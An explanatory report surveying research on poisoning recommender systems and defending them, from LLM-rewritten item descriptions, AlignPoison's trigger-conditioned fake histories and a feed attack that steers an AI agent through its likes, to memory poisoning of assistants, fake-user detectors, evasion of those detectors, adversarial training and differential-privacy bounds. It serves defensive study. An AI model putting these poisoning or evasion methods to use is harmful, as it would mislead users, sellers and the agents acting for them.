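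About 70% of the films had no tags, so the researchers also had a language model describe every film and extracted tags from the descriptions. They present this as a partial defence, and moderately popular films did keep their positions. But popular films became much easier to demote. With the generated tags, changing one tag per film cut their hit ratio from 37.5% to 19.8%.

A follow-up paper, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to rewrite about 10% of the words in selected film descriptions. The rewrites added emotional language, phrases borrowed from other films, or both. The table gives the attacked films' average position, where 1 is the top of the list, and the range across the three kinds of rewriting. The final lists use a user profile written by a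 language model.

| Attacker's aim | Model | Candidates, before | Candidates, after | Final list, before | Final list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise rarely seen films | OpenAI | 31.5 | 25.2 to 28.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 to 8.3 |
| Raise rarely seen films | Sentence Transformer | 21.0 | 29.2 to 33.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| Lower popular films | OpenAI | 25.6 | 20.6 to 24.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 to 5.9 |
| Lower popular films | Sentence Transformer | 27.0 | 21.7 to 25.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 to 4.8 |

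With a second kind of user profile included, rarely seen films moved up in eight of nine comparisons with the OpenAI model but in only one of nine with Sentence Transformer, an open embedding model. Popular films, which the attacker wanted to push down, moved up in 16 of 18 comparisons. Nazary and colleagues conclude that rewriting can demote popular films, but their figures don't support this. The samples also look very small. One average position is exactly 1.00 and another exactly 3.00, as one would expect if only a few attacked films reached the lists.

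In one study, edited tags pushed popular films down and failed to lift rare ones. In the other, edited descriptions lifted rare films under one model and tended to lift popular films as well. The studies changed different text and measured success differently, so neither result refutes the other. Together they suggest that rewriting text moves items up or down the rankings, but that an attacker has poor control over the direction. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes malicious item texts as easy to produce and likely to work across different models. The Sentence Transformer results give reason to doubt that they work across models, at least when the edits are light and not tuned to a particular system.

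### Items as generated codes

Some newer recommenders compress each item's text or video into a short code, and a language model generates the code of the next item to recommend, one part at a time. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used three-part codes for products. Similar products can share part of a code. In one example, a digital caliper and an angle gauge have the same first number. The model takes the codes of a user's purchases, in order, and continues the sequence.

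In this experiment the attacker could not change the item text and had to add fake histories, as in older attacks. The aim was conditional promotion, where the system recommends the target only after a user has interacted with a certain popular item, the trigger. The researchers paired targets from the least popular 20% of items with triggers from the 20 most popular. They ran the same test histories, each ending with a trigger, through a clean model and a poisoned one, and subtracted the clean model's hit ratio from the poisoned model's. The table shows this difference for top-ten lists, in percentage points.

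| Dataset | Fake share | Random histories ending in the target | The same, with the trigger just before the target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

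Adding the target to more histories had almost no effect on its own. Placing it directly after the trigger raised the hit ratio on all three datasets, because the model learns which item follows which. This placement accounted for more than half of AlignPoison's gain on the product datasets and less than half on the short videos. AlignPoison also uses the recommender's responses to the attacker's queries to choose the items that come before the trigger. On the product datasets, this choice helped most when the attacker had few fake histories, much as optimised profiles did in the older rating experiments. On office products with 1% fake histories, it added only 0.4 points over random items. On the short videos, it added about 12 points with 0.5% fake histories and 13 with 1%.

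The budgets were small. The industrial dataset has 36,619 training interactions, so a 0.5% budget allowed at most about 184 fake histories, divided among all the targets. In one example, a metal clamp was missing from the clean model's top 50 for a customer who had just looked at the caliper, but ranked first after the attack. But the gains apply only to users whose latest action was a trigger, so the target's exposure across the whole platform would rise by much less.

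Recommendations for other users changed little on the two product datasets. On the video data, the top-ten hit ratio for genuine next choices fell by about a third, from 0.06 to 0.04, with 0.5% fake histories, though Zhang and colleagues call the drop minor.

The AlignPoison attack was also tested against two detectors. One spreads suspicion through the network of users and items, starting from a few unusual accounts. With its threshold set to flag 1% of genuine users, it caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about what random flagging would achieve. The other looks for histories that the model represents unusually. Its score, the chance of ranking a random fake history as more suspicious than a random genuine one, was between 0.64 and 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. This detector did better on the older bandwagon attack, scoring between 0.88 and 0.94.

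### A feed that follows an agent's likes

The experiments so far measure the damage straight after the attack. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, instead let the victim react for 400 rounds. The victim was an AI agent, a language model that can act on its own, running a person's social media account. The setting was *OASIS* (2024), a simulator in which agents with written profiles read recommended posts and decide whether to like or repost them. In the version that Xing and colleagues used, the recommender scores each post as follows:

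score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

The second factor lets an attacker pull unrelated posts into the feed. Suppose the last ordinary post to make the cut has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile, and a planted post has 0.68. Before any likes, the planted post is left out. Once the agent's recent likes are all near-copies of the planted post, its score is 0.68 × 2, or 1.36. Under the paper's assumptions, the ordinary post's similarity to those likes is about 0.80 × 0.68, or 0.54, so it scores 0.80 × 1.54, or 1.24, and the planted post displaces it. By the same calculation, a post with a similarity to the profile below about 0.59 could never enter the feed this way.

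The agent first has to like such posts, so the attacker plants a chain of posts that starts close to the user's interests and moves away in small steps. Xing and colleagues tested this on 50 profiles, with about 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones in five stages. In each round, the recommender picked the 100 highest-scoring posts as candidates and showed the agent ten of them at random. Across six language models, posts from the last stage first filled half the feed after 179 to 247 rounds on average. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts were too dissimilar to the profile to become candidates without the agent's likes, but did so with them. The agents liked 32 to 57 of these posts.

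The feed shifted even though the agent running on GPT-5.4-nano liked the planted posts only about as often as ordinary ones. A long enough chain of planted posts reached all 50 simulated users, while last-stage posts planted alone still reached 40. Giving recent likes more weight made the later stages arrive sooner. Instructing the agent to prefer variety slowed the shift and reduced the number of planted posts that got in.

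The experiment covered one user at a time and left out other people's likes and the age of posts, both of which affect real feeds. The attacker also had to know the victim's profile. Planted posts made up about 9% of all available posts. On a large platform, more ordinary posts would closely match the user, so a planted post would have to beat a higher score.

The study measures what the agent saw and liked, but not whether its later decisions changed. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tests this by showing an agent two mirrored sets of five documents and comparing six decisions it makes afterwards. The concern is that posts that look ordinary individually can together present a one-sided picture.

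### What an assistant remembers

Xing and colleagues repeated their test with OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a user's behalf, and restarted the agent every round so that it remembered nothing. Planted posts still took up much of the feed, because the platform kept the record of likes. Many assistants also keep a record of their own. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite for attacks on this record, describes a cycle with two steps:

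memory after a session = update(memory before it, record of the session)

context for the next session = retrieve(memory, the user's new request)

The record of a session includes whatever the assistant read, so a web page or message can end up in memory although the user never wrote or approved it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the attack works only if the assistant stores the harmful part, even though it may summarise or filter what it reads, and later retrieves that part and acts on it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for assuming that attackers have direct access to the memory, or for storing the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent. Storing and retrieving more makes an assistant better at long tasks, but according to *From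 Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) it also gives attackers more opportunities.

Yang and colleagues attacked a recommender in which each product has its own agent, with a memory that the system updates as users respond to the product. The attacker could change only one product's description. The altered text kept the product's memory from updating properly, so the seller's version stayed in place. The recommender, which ran on the older GPT-3.5 model, ranked the target among ten products. The attack increased how often the target ranked first from 5% to 40% on CDs, from 3% to 24% on office products and from 4% to 23% on musical instruments. With six simpler ways of altering the description, the target never ranked first more than 8% of the time on the same system. These effects are much larger than those of light rewriting on MovieLens, but newer models may handle such text differently.

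### Which defences carry over

Limits on accounts do little against a seller who edits one description, since the seller needs only one account and may be a real, verified business. They remain useful against attacks that need fake histories, such as AlignPoison, and can also weaken attacks that combine fake histories with text edits. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) found that simple text edits promoted products least when used alone and became more effective when the attacker added fake histories. In the OASIS experiment, the likes came from the victim's genuine account, so a check on accounts would have to cover the people who post.

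Anomaly detection has to examine the items as well as the users' behaviour. *VENOMREC* (2026) describes an attack on recommenders that use both text and images. In its test on clothing data, a filter that examined user histories left the target's exposure in top-20 lists unchanged at 71.7%, and two methods of cleaning up the text reduced it only to 71.0% and 68.2%. Paraphrasing the descriptions did not stop the attack by Yang and colleagues either, and it made the attack stronger on office products.

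Newer detectors use language models to judge the text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, P-Scanner, which learns from many artificially poisoned titles. *GuardAgent* argues that earlier detectors mostly look for unnatural words and miss fluent promotional writing. Honest sellers also write fluent promotional text. In an experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a language model rewrites one product's description to appeal to AI shoppers and is instructed not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. A detector would have to allow that text but block a misleading version that reads just as well.

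Differential privacy over users applies in principle to AlignPoison's fake histories, although the guarantee weakens as more of them are added. It doesn't cover product descriptions, which aren't any user's data. It also doesn't protect an agent from its own likes or memories, because personal recommendations are supposed to depend on them.

Provenance logs can cover every attack route if they record changes to item text and the origin of each memory as well as clicks and ratings. Nazary and colleagues call for tracking the provenance of item descriptions, and an assistant could sign its memories to make later tampering visible. These records let an operator find and reverse a harmful edit, but they do not stop the recommender from using a misleading description in the meantime.

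## Experiments on detecting fake users and training despite them

Once fake users are in the data, an operator can remove them before training or train the model in a way that limits their influence. Researchers judge a detector by its recall, the share of fake users it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake. Some report, instead of precision, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine users flagged. Fake users are usually rare, so a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag more genuine users than fake ones.

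### Features of individual profiles

The oldest detectors turn each user's ratings into a handful of numbers, called features, and train a classifier to separate genuine users from fake ones. One feature measures how far a user's ratings lie from everyone else's:

deviation = (1/N) × Σ |user's rating − item's mean rating| / number of ratings the item has

The sum covers the N items the user has rated. Dividing each deviation by the item's number of ratings gives obscure items more weight. A rating two stars from the mean adds 0.5 to the sum if the item has four ratings, but only 0.005 if it has 400. A fake user who gives 5 stars to an obscure target therefore tends to score high. Another feature is a user's average similarity to their nearest neighbours, which tends to be high for fake users because their ratings are generated the same way.

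Williams, in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, combined these two features, which Paul-Alexandru Chirita and colleagues had proposed, with 13 others. Several of the 13 measure signs of a particular attack, such as a large gap between a user's ratings of the suspected targets and of everything else. Williams added 19 simulated attacks to half of MovieLens 100K, trained a classifier on it, and tested the classifier on the other half. The training data included a segment attack aimed at Harrison Ford fans, while the test used one aimed at horror fans.

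With 1% fake users, the classifier caught 70% to 100% of them in the random, average, bandwagon and segment attacks, and wrongly flagged 0.5% to 3% of real users. These figures imply that between about a fifth and two-thirds of the flagged users were fake. The average and segment attacks were harder to detect when each fake user rated only 3% of the films, because a short profile gives the classifier little data. With 0.5% fake users, the classifier detected the segment attack very poorly. It also did badly against small "love/hate" attacks, in which fake users give the target 1 star and everything else 5. In very large attacks, the fake users changed the overall statistics so much that their ratings began to look normal.

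### Fake users who vary together

A classifier needs labelled examples of fake users, which a real operator may not have. Mehta and Nejdl avoided this with principal component analysis (PCA), a method that summarises a large table by its main directions of variation. It starts from the covariance between each pair of users:

covariance(u, v) = (1/m) × Σ (u's rating − u's mean) × (v's rating − v's mean)

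The sum covers all m items. The covariance is large if two users rate the same items above and below their own averages. Genuine users share some tastes but differ in many ways. Fake profiles from one recipe vary together, so they stand out as a group in the covariances, and PCA can separate them without examples of earlier attacks.

The method's detection rate depends heavily on how the fake users are generated. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, tested it on six attacks with 1% fake users. On MovieLens 1M, it caught 53% of the fake users in a random attack and 75% in a bandwagon attack, but none in the four attacks that used machine learning. It also flagged about 17% of genuine users. On a set of news clicks, it caught every fake user in one of the machine-learning attacks and none in the bandwagon attack, while flagging more than 40% of genuine readers.

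PCA works better as a preprocessing step for a classifier. In *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, Entezari and Papalexakis used PCA to reduce each Gowalla user's check-ins to 20 numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers. The classifier caught about 85% of the 131 fake users in one optimised attack on popular places. However, it was trained on labelled fakes from the same attack, so an operator facing an unknown attack should expect to catch a smaller share.

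They also tried a defence that needs no labels and doesn't single out any users. It splits the table of users and items into blocks and rebuilds each block using only its strongest patterns. A few fake users among thousands of genuine ones should contribute mostly to the weak patterns, which this step discards. The next table gives the hit ratio for the promoted places in top-50 lists and the overall hit ratio, which measures how often the lists contain places that users actually visited.

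| Data and defence | Promoted places | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 10.2% | 75.9% |
| Attack, no defence | 14.2% | 75.8% |
| Attack, PCA and classifier | 11.0% | 75.9% |
| Attack, blocks of 300 rebuilt from 80 patterns | 10.9% | 75.1% |
| Attack, blocks of 150 rebuilt from 20 patterns | 10.0% | 71.7% |

The milder rebuilding removed most of the attack's effect and reduced accuracy slightly. The stronger one removed all of the effect but lowered the overall hit ratio by about four percentage points, because weak patterns also reflect the tastes of small groups of genuine users.

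### Groups, timing and item descriptions

An attack needs several accounts that favour the same target, so some detectors look for suspicious groups. Li and colleagues compared three such methods. CBS starts from anomalous behaviour and spreads suspicion through the links between users and items. GAGE represents the network of users and items as vectors and looks for clusters. DGA-MFCA combines several descriptions of each user's behaviour and looks for accounts whose ratings appear coordinated.

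The same experiment included two language models that read the titles and descriptions of the items in a user's history. A filter that needs little computation first picks out users who closely resemble someone else or who concentrate on unpopular items. The language model then judges whether each of these histories makes sense as one person's taste. Llama-3-70B did this without being trained for the task. SemanticShield is a much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained on labelled examples of the six attacks.

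The table averages recall and false alarms over all six attacks and derives precision from the 1% share of fake users.

| Detector | Films: recall | Films: precision | News: recall | News: precision | Clothing: recall | Clothing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21% | 1% | 34% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| CBS | 95% | 37% | 86% | 34% | 77% | 30% |
| GAGE | 40% | 2% | 83% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
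| DGA-MFCA | 59% | 6% | 81% | 5% | 65% | 8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93% | 56% | 86% | 47% | 92% | 29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 93% | 99% | 81% | 100% | 66% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between attacks. DGA-MFCA caught every fake user in the random attack on the film data and none in the random attacks on the news and clothing data. CBS was much more consistent, but it caught only 27% of the fake users in one learned attack on the clothing data. A similar detector caught almost none of AlignPoison's fake users.

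SemanticShield also caught at least 96.7% of the fake users in two attacks that were absent from its training, which is good evidence that it learned more than the six attacks it was trained on. However, those two attacks chose items to influence a recommender and did not have to make the histories plausible to a reader. An attacker who expected a language model to check the histories could give each fake user a consistent interest, such as horror films or running shoes. Li and colleagues did not test this.

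The timing of ratings provides evidence that the ratings alone lack. Williams notes that an account with 100 ratings in one minute is almost certainly automated, and that a burst of identical high ratings for one item is suspicious. To test a timing-based detector, Williams divided seven months of MovieLens ratings into three-day intervals, treated the first two months as trustworthy, and scattered fake ratings over a later period of about 60 days. The detector flagged an interval if a film's average rating moved further from its earlier average than chance would explain. It identified the attacked intervals well.

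A related test compared each film's average rating with those of similar films. It worked poorly against small attacks on well-liked films with many ratings, because a few extra 5-star ratings barely move a high average. Both tests identify items under attack rather than the accounts responsible, so an operator can investigate a false alarm without having excluded anyone.

### When most flagged accounts are genuine

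Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. A detector that catches 95% of fake users and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, along with 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine users. Only about a third of the 29,300 flagged accounts are fake. CBS had similar rates on the film data.

Precision falls further when the attack is smaller. With 0.05% fake users, a share that Mao and colleagues tested, the same detector would catch 475 fake accounts and flag 19,990 genuine users, so about one in 43 flagged accounts would be fake. With 1% fake users and the same recall, the detector would need to wrongly flag no more than about 0.05% of genuine users to reach 95% precision. SemanticShield came close on film data, where it wrongly flagged 0.07% of genuine users, but it wrongly flagged 0.51% on clothing data.

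Entezari and Papalexakis consider it safe to remove a genuine user by mistake. Williams's results support this view for average accuracy. Removing about 3% of genuine users from the training data raised the average prediction error from 0.7742 to 0.7772 stars, which was not statistically significant.

Detection errors affect some genuine users more than others, which the average error rate doesn't show. People with unusual tastes score high on the deviation feature, especially if they rate obscure items. New users have short profiles, which Williams found make it harder to tell an attacker from a genuine user with eccentric tastes. Very active users are at risk too, because profile length was among the most informative features. If the operator discards a genuine user's data, that user may get worse recommendations, and so may the few others who share their tastes. Williams describes matching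 people with similar peculiarities as one of the main strengths of collaborative filtering.

An operator can reduce this harm by giving flagged accounts less weight in training, or by sending them to a second, more demanding check, instead of removing them outright. The language-model detectors already work in two stages, with a first filter that only selects which users' histories are passed to the model.

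### Training that tolerates fake users

Trimming leaves the decision about suspicious data to the training procedure. The operator trains a model, sets aside the ratings it predicts worst, trains again on the rest, and repeats:

choose θ and S to minimise the total error of model θ on the ratings in S, where S holds a fixed share of all ratings

If the share is 95%, training can leave out the 5% of ratings that fit worst. This helps when genuine ratings outnumber fake ones for the item under attack. Suppose a simple model predicts each item's average rating, and an attacker adds 50 ratings of 5 stars to an item with 500 genuine ratings of 2 stars. The average rises to 2.27, the fake ratings are 2.73 stars away from it, and trimming removes them first. If the item has only five genuine ratings, the average rises to 4.73, so the genuine ratings become the outliers and trimming removes them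 instead. The method therefore fails for new and obscure items, which are also the easiest to push.

Adversarial training keeps all the data. It prepares the model for small, harmful changes to the vectors it has learned, since changes of this kind are how fake users do their damage. The training loss has two parts:

total loss = L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

Θ is the set of all user and item vectors, and L is the usual training error. Δ is the shift in the vectors, of size at most ε, that increases the error most, and λ is the weight of the second term. The trained model's recommendations should stay good when its vectors move a little. Sharpness-Aware Poisoning uses the same mathematical idea to strengthen an attack.

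In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (NeurIPS 2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues asked why this works. They analysed a simplified recommender with a single item, which each user either likes or dislikes. The vectors of users who like the item scatter randomly around one average vector, and the vectors of users who dislike it scatter around its opposite. The system predicts a user's opinion from the sign of the inner product between the user's vector and the item's.

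Zhang and colleagues proved that, from the same starting point, one more round of adversarial training leaves a lower probability of error than one more round of ordinary training. This holds with and without fake users, provided that the scatter is small and the shift stays below a limit:

ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (ηλ)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the user's vector, ‖ū‖ is the length of the average vector, and η is the size of each training step. Part of the advantage may come from faster training, because even with a shift of zero, the total loss is 1 + λ times the ordinary loss, which makes every step larger. The theorem also compares two ways of training but doesn't limit the damage an attack can do, whereas certified robustness would.

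The limit does suggest an improvement, because users with longer vectors can tolerate larger shifts. Standard adversarial training uses the same maximum for everyone. PamaCF, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, sets it separately for each user:

maximum shift for user u = ρ / (1 + e^(−(‖u‖ − m)/m))

The average length of all user vectors is m, and ρ is a constant. A user with a vector of average length gets half of ρ, and one with a vector twice as long gets 73% of it.

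They tested PamaCF against attacks that used 1% fake users to target five obscure items, none of which had appeared in anyone's top 50 before the attack. These are the average hit ratios for top-50 lists on Gowalla, with matrix factorisation as the recommender. "Neural" is the attack designed for deep learning recommenders.

| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | Neural | RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
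| None | 0.148% | 0.120% | 0.201% | 0.246% |
| StDenoise, which filters out unlikely interactions | 0.200% | 0.165% | 0.292% | 0.355% |
| GraphRfi, which detects fake users during training | 0.159% | 0.154% | 0.174% | 0.206% |
| APR, standard adversarial training | 0.201% | 0.184% | 0.034% | 0.261% |
| PamaCF | 0.070% | 0.064% | 0.021% | 0.079% |

Some defences did worse than no defence. StDenoise raised the target items' average hit ratio in all four attacks, and standard adversarial training raised it in three, though the results varied considerably between runs. PamaCF lowered it in all four, and against RevAdv it cut the typical target's reach from about 73 to 24 of the 29,858 users. The paper gives PamaCF's average improvement over the best rival defence as 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another, while its main results work out at about 49%.

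PamaCF also improved recommendations when there was no attack, raising the share of users' held-out places that appeared in their top 20 from 11.35% to 13.48%. This gives operators a reason to adopt it even if they don't know whether anyone is attacking. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean data.

#### Defences against newer attacks

In 2026, Xie and colleagues tested three defences against newer attacks: PCA, which they used to remove suspected fake users; PamaCF; and APT, in which the defender adds its own fake users to make the model more robust. The table shows how often at least one of the five targets appeared in a top-ten list on MovieLens 1M.

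| Model | Attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | RevAdv | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| BPR | RevAdv, sharpness-aware | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| LightGCN | RevAdv | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| LightGCN | RevAdv, sharpness-aware | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

Every defence lowered the hit ratio, but the sharpness-aware attack still achieved a higher ratio against the best defence than the older version of RevAdv did with no defence in place. Each ratio includes a few targets that would have reached the lists without an attack.

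The tests of attacks on one group of users allow a clearer estimate because Xie and colleagues also measured the gap between women's and men's hit ratios without an attack. Across six attacks on two models, PCA removed 8–59% of the extra gap created by the attack, APT removed 12–61%, and PamaCF removed 36–76%. PamaCF removed the largest share in all 12 cases. These shares assume that the defences would not change the gap if there were no attack.

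Xie and colleagues also plotted the users' vectors. RevAdv's fake users formed tight clusters, while those of the sharpness-aware version were spread among the genuine users, which they take as a sign that this version is harder to detect. The PCA results offer little support for this. PCA lowered the hit ratio of the sharpness-aware version by 0.19 percentage points on BPR and 0.18 on LightGCN, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for RevAdv. The sharpness-aware version seems to do well mainly because its effect is stronger to begin with.

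### Attackers who know the detector

None of the attacks in those tests was tuned to the defence it faced. Critics of detection argue that any detector will fail once attackers know how it works, because they can change whatever feature it relies on. Williams tested this with three small disguises: adding random noise to the fake users' filler ratings, shifting all of these ratings up or down, and giving the target one star less than the maximum.

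The lower target rating made little difference to detection, but noise and shifting reduced the classifier's recall on the average attack by more than 37% when profiles were short. Without a detector, the disguised attacks moved predictions almost as far as the originals did.

Evading other detectors can weaken an attack more. Mao and colleagues studied an attack that promotes a target by pairing it with another item in the fake histories. With 0.1% fake users, the attack was strongest when every fake user had both items, but that version was also easier for a simple statistical test to detect. With 0.05% (five fake users), the attack's strength showed no clear relation to how many of them had the pair. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive attack that weakens several detectors and still promotes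 its target better than earlier attacks. Together, these results show that attackers can often evade a known detector, and that the resulting loss of effect ranges from almost nothing to substantial.

Williams replies to the critics that a detector can be useful without catching every attack. If it reliably catches the most efficient ones, attackers have to use weaker profiles and more of them, and a large attack is easier to notice from its timing. Suppose a detector catches 95% of ordinary fake users, so an attacker needs 20 accounts for each one that survives. A disguise lowers the detector's recall to 60% and reduces each account's effect by 10%. If the total effect is proportional to the number of surviving accounts, the attacker now needs 1/(0.4 × 0.9), or about 2.8, disguised accounts to match the effect of one ordinary account that survives. The disguise removes most of the detector's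 protection, but the attack still needs nearly three times as many accounts as it would with no detector.

Adding a second defence can limit the effect of disguised fake users. Williams's disguises worked best with short profiles, so Williams tested a recommender that gives less weight to the similarity between two users who have rated fewer than 50 of the same films. With this change and the classifier, the largest shift from any tested attack was 0.06 stars, compared with 0.86 for the basic recommender. Williams notes that the combination may work less well against fake users who rate popular films, because they share more ratings with genuine users. The rule also gives less weight to genuine newcomers.

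## What can be proved when the number of fake users is limited

A proof of certified robustness has to cover every attack within a stated limit, usually on the number or share of fake users. Most such proofs rely either on random noise, which limits any single user's effect on the trained model, or on a vote among many models, where each user's data is used to train only some of them.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

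Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people whose data a system learns from. It requires that changing one unit of data, such as one user, barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, a randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and for any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

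This ε is unrelated to the ε that limits the shift in adversarial training. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If δ is zero and an obscure film has a 1% chance of appearing on somebody's list, one additional user can raise that chance to at most 1.105%. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.7%. A nonzero δ adds a small amount to these limits.

The same inequality limits poisoning, as Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed. Their attacker knows all the training data and the training procedure, but not the random noise that the procedure will draw. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k records. A cost, which is never negative, measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and J is its average over the random noise. If δ is zero, then

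J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean data)

The proof starts with a single changed record. For any number a, the definition of differential privacy applies to the set of models whose cost exceeds a, so the probability of that set under the clean data is at most e^ε times its probability under the poisoned data. Because the cost is non-negative, its average is the integral of this probability over all a ≥ 0, and the averages obey the same inequality. One changed record can therefore lower J by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing k records amounts to making k single-record changes in turn, so J stays at or above e^(−kε) times its clean value. This bound holds whatever the changed records contain.

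The attacker therefore needs at least ln(τ)/ε changes to cut the cost by a factor of τ. The table gives the minimum number of fake users, assuming the protected unit is one user.

| Attacker's aim | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the cost | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| Cut the cost to a tenth | 231 | 24 | 3 |

A real attack may need more fake users than this. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Differential privacy may protect better than the bound implies, or stronger attacks may exist. With many fake users, the guarantee has no practical value. For 1,000 fake users at ε = 0.1, it ensures only that the attacker's cost cannot fall below e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44), of its value on clean data.

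The theorem also applies to promotion, where the attacker's success is easier to express as a gain than a cost. With k fake users, an attacker can multiply the average gain by at most e^(kε). In the Yelp experiment by Fang, Gong and Liu, 58 fake accounts raised a target's hit ratio from 0.15% to 22.6% in a recommender without differential privacy. If a private recommender had the same starting value and ε = 0.1, the limit would be 0.15% × e^5.8, or about 50%, which would not rule out a rise to 22.6%. At ε = 0.01, the limit would be 0.27%. Experiments are needed to determine whether a recommender can still make useful recommendations with that much noise.

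#### Why the unit has to be the user

The bounds so far depend on the number of fake users, which is correct only if the privacy guarantee covers all of a user's data together. Many systems protect single ratings instead. Under rating-level privacy, a fake user with 100 ratings makes 100 changes, and by the group privacy property the exponent is then 100ε. At ε = 0.1, this account could multiply the attacker's gain by up to e^10, or about 22,000, compared with 1.105 under user-level privacy. Two systems with ε = 0.1 can therefore offer very different protection against poisoning, depending on whether they protect users or single ratings.

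User-level privacy applies to each account, so ten accounts run by one person count as ten units. It limits only the influence that users have on each other, so a service can train its item vectors privately and then combine them with a person's own history to recommend items to them. The limit on fake users' influence still holds, because the noise has already restricted their effect on the item vectors.

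#### What δ changes

Practical training methods usually need a δ above zero. For a cost that cannot exceed C, Ma and colleagues proved the weaker bound

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) × (J(clean data) + B) − B, where B = Cδ/(e^ε − 1)

When δ = 0, the attacker can never bring the average cost to exactly zero, but when δ is positive, the lower bound on that cost reaches zero at a finite number of fake users. Suppose the clean cost is at its maximum and ε = 0.1. If δ = 0.01, the bound reaches zero at 25 fake users, where the δ = 0 bound would still guarantee 8% of the clean cost. If δ = 0.00001, it reaches zero at 93 fake users, where the δ = 0 bound already guarantees less than 0.01%.

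A small δ matters more for rare events. In the Yelp example with ε = 0.01, a δ of 0.00001 raises the limit on the hit ratio from 0.27% to 0.35%. Most items a seller would want to promote start with hit ratios this low.

### Leaving large groups to other defences

*Differential privacy and data poisoning* (Jeff Wu, 2017) discusses whether a guarantee against small groups is worth having, using the example of the Netflix dataset, which has about 100 million ratings of 20,000 films by 500,000 people. The average film has 5,000 ratings. If 1% of users are malicious and all rate the same film, they add another 5,000. Wu doubts that any algorithm could distinguish such an attack from real enthusiasm if the fake users rate other films plausibly.

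A single user can do damage too, for instance by giving bad ratings to every film but one. Differential privacy limits this kind of attack well. For a small group of g users, e^(gε) is close to 1 + gε, so the possible damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts the attacker creates. Wu considers this reasonable if accounts are costly, but raises the objection that the attacker chooses g.

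The proposed answer is to guarantee protection only up to some fraction of all users, and to catch larger groups by other means, such as patterns in when accounts appear. This works only if the operator can detect every group too large for the guarantee to cover. At ε = 0.1, differential privacy keeps the possible increase below a factor of two for up to six fake users, or about 0.001% of 500,000. The attacks by Mao and colleagues used 0.05%, or 250 accounts here. To limit 250 accounts to a factor of two, the operator would need ε below about 0.003. Otherwise the operator has to detect groups of between seven and 250 accounts, and detectors that examine ratings have the most trouble with small groups. Making accounts more expensive or detecting smaller groups narrows the range of group sizes that neither defence covers.

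### Certifying a single recommendation

A limit on average cost doesn't tell an operator whether one particular recommendation could change. For that, the operator can train a private model many times with fresh noise and recommend whatever comes out on top most often. Suppose film A wins in 90% of runs and film B in the other 10%. With k fake users, A's share cannot fall below 90% × e^(−kε), and B's cannot rise above 10% × e^(kε). Film A is certain to stay ahead as long as

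k < ln(0.9/0.1) / (2ε)

At ε = 0.1, this covers up to ten fake users.

More noise doesn't always extend this guarantee. If the operator halves ε to 0.05 and the added noise moves the shares to 60% and 40%, the limit falls from ten fake users to four. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) reports this effect in its experiments, where stronger privacy put a tighter limit on the attack's success but did not always let the researchers certify more predictions.

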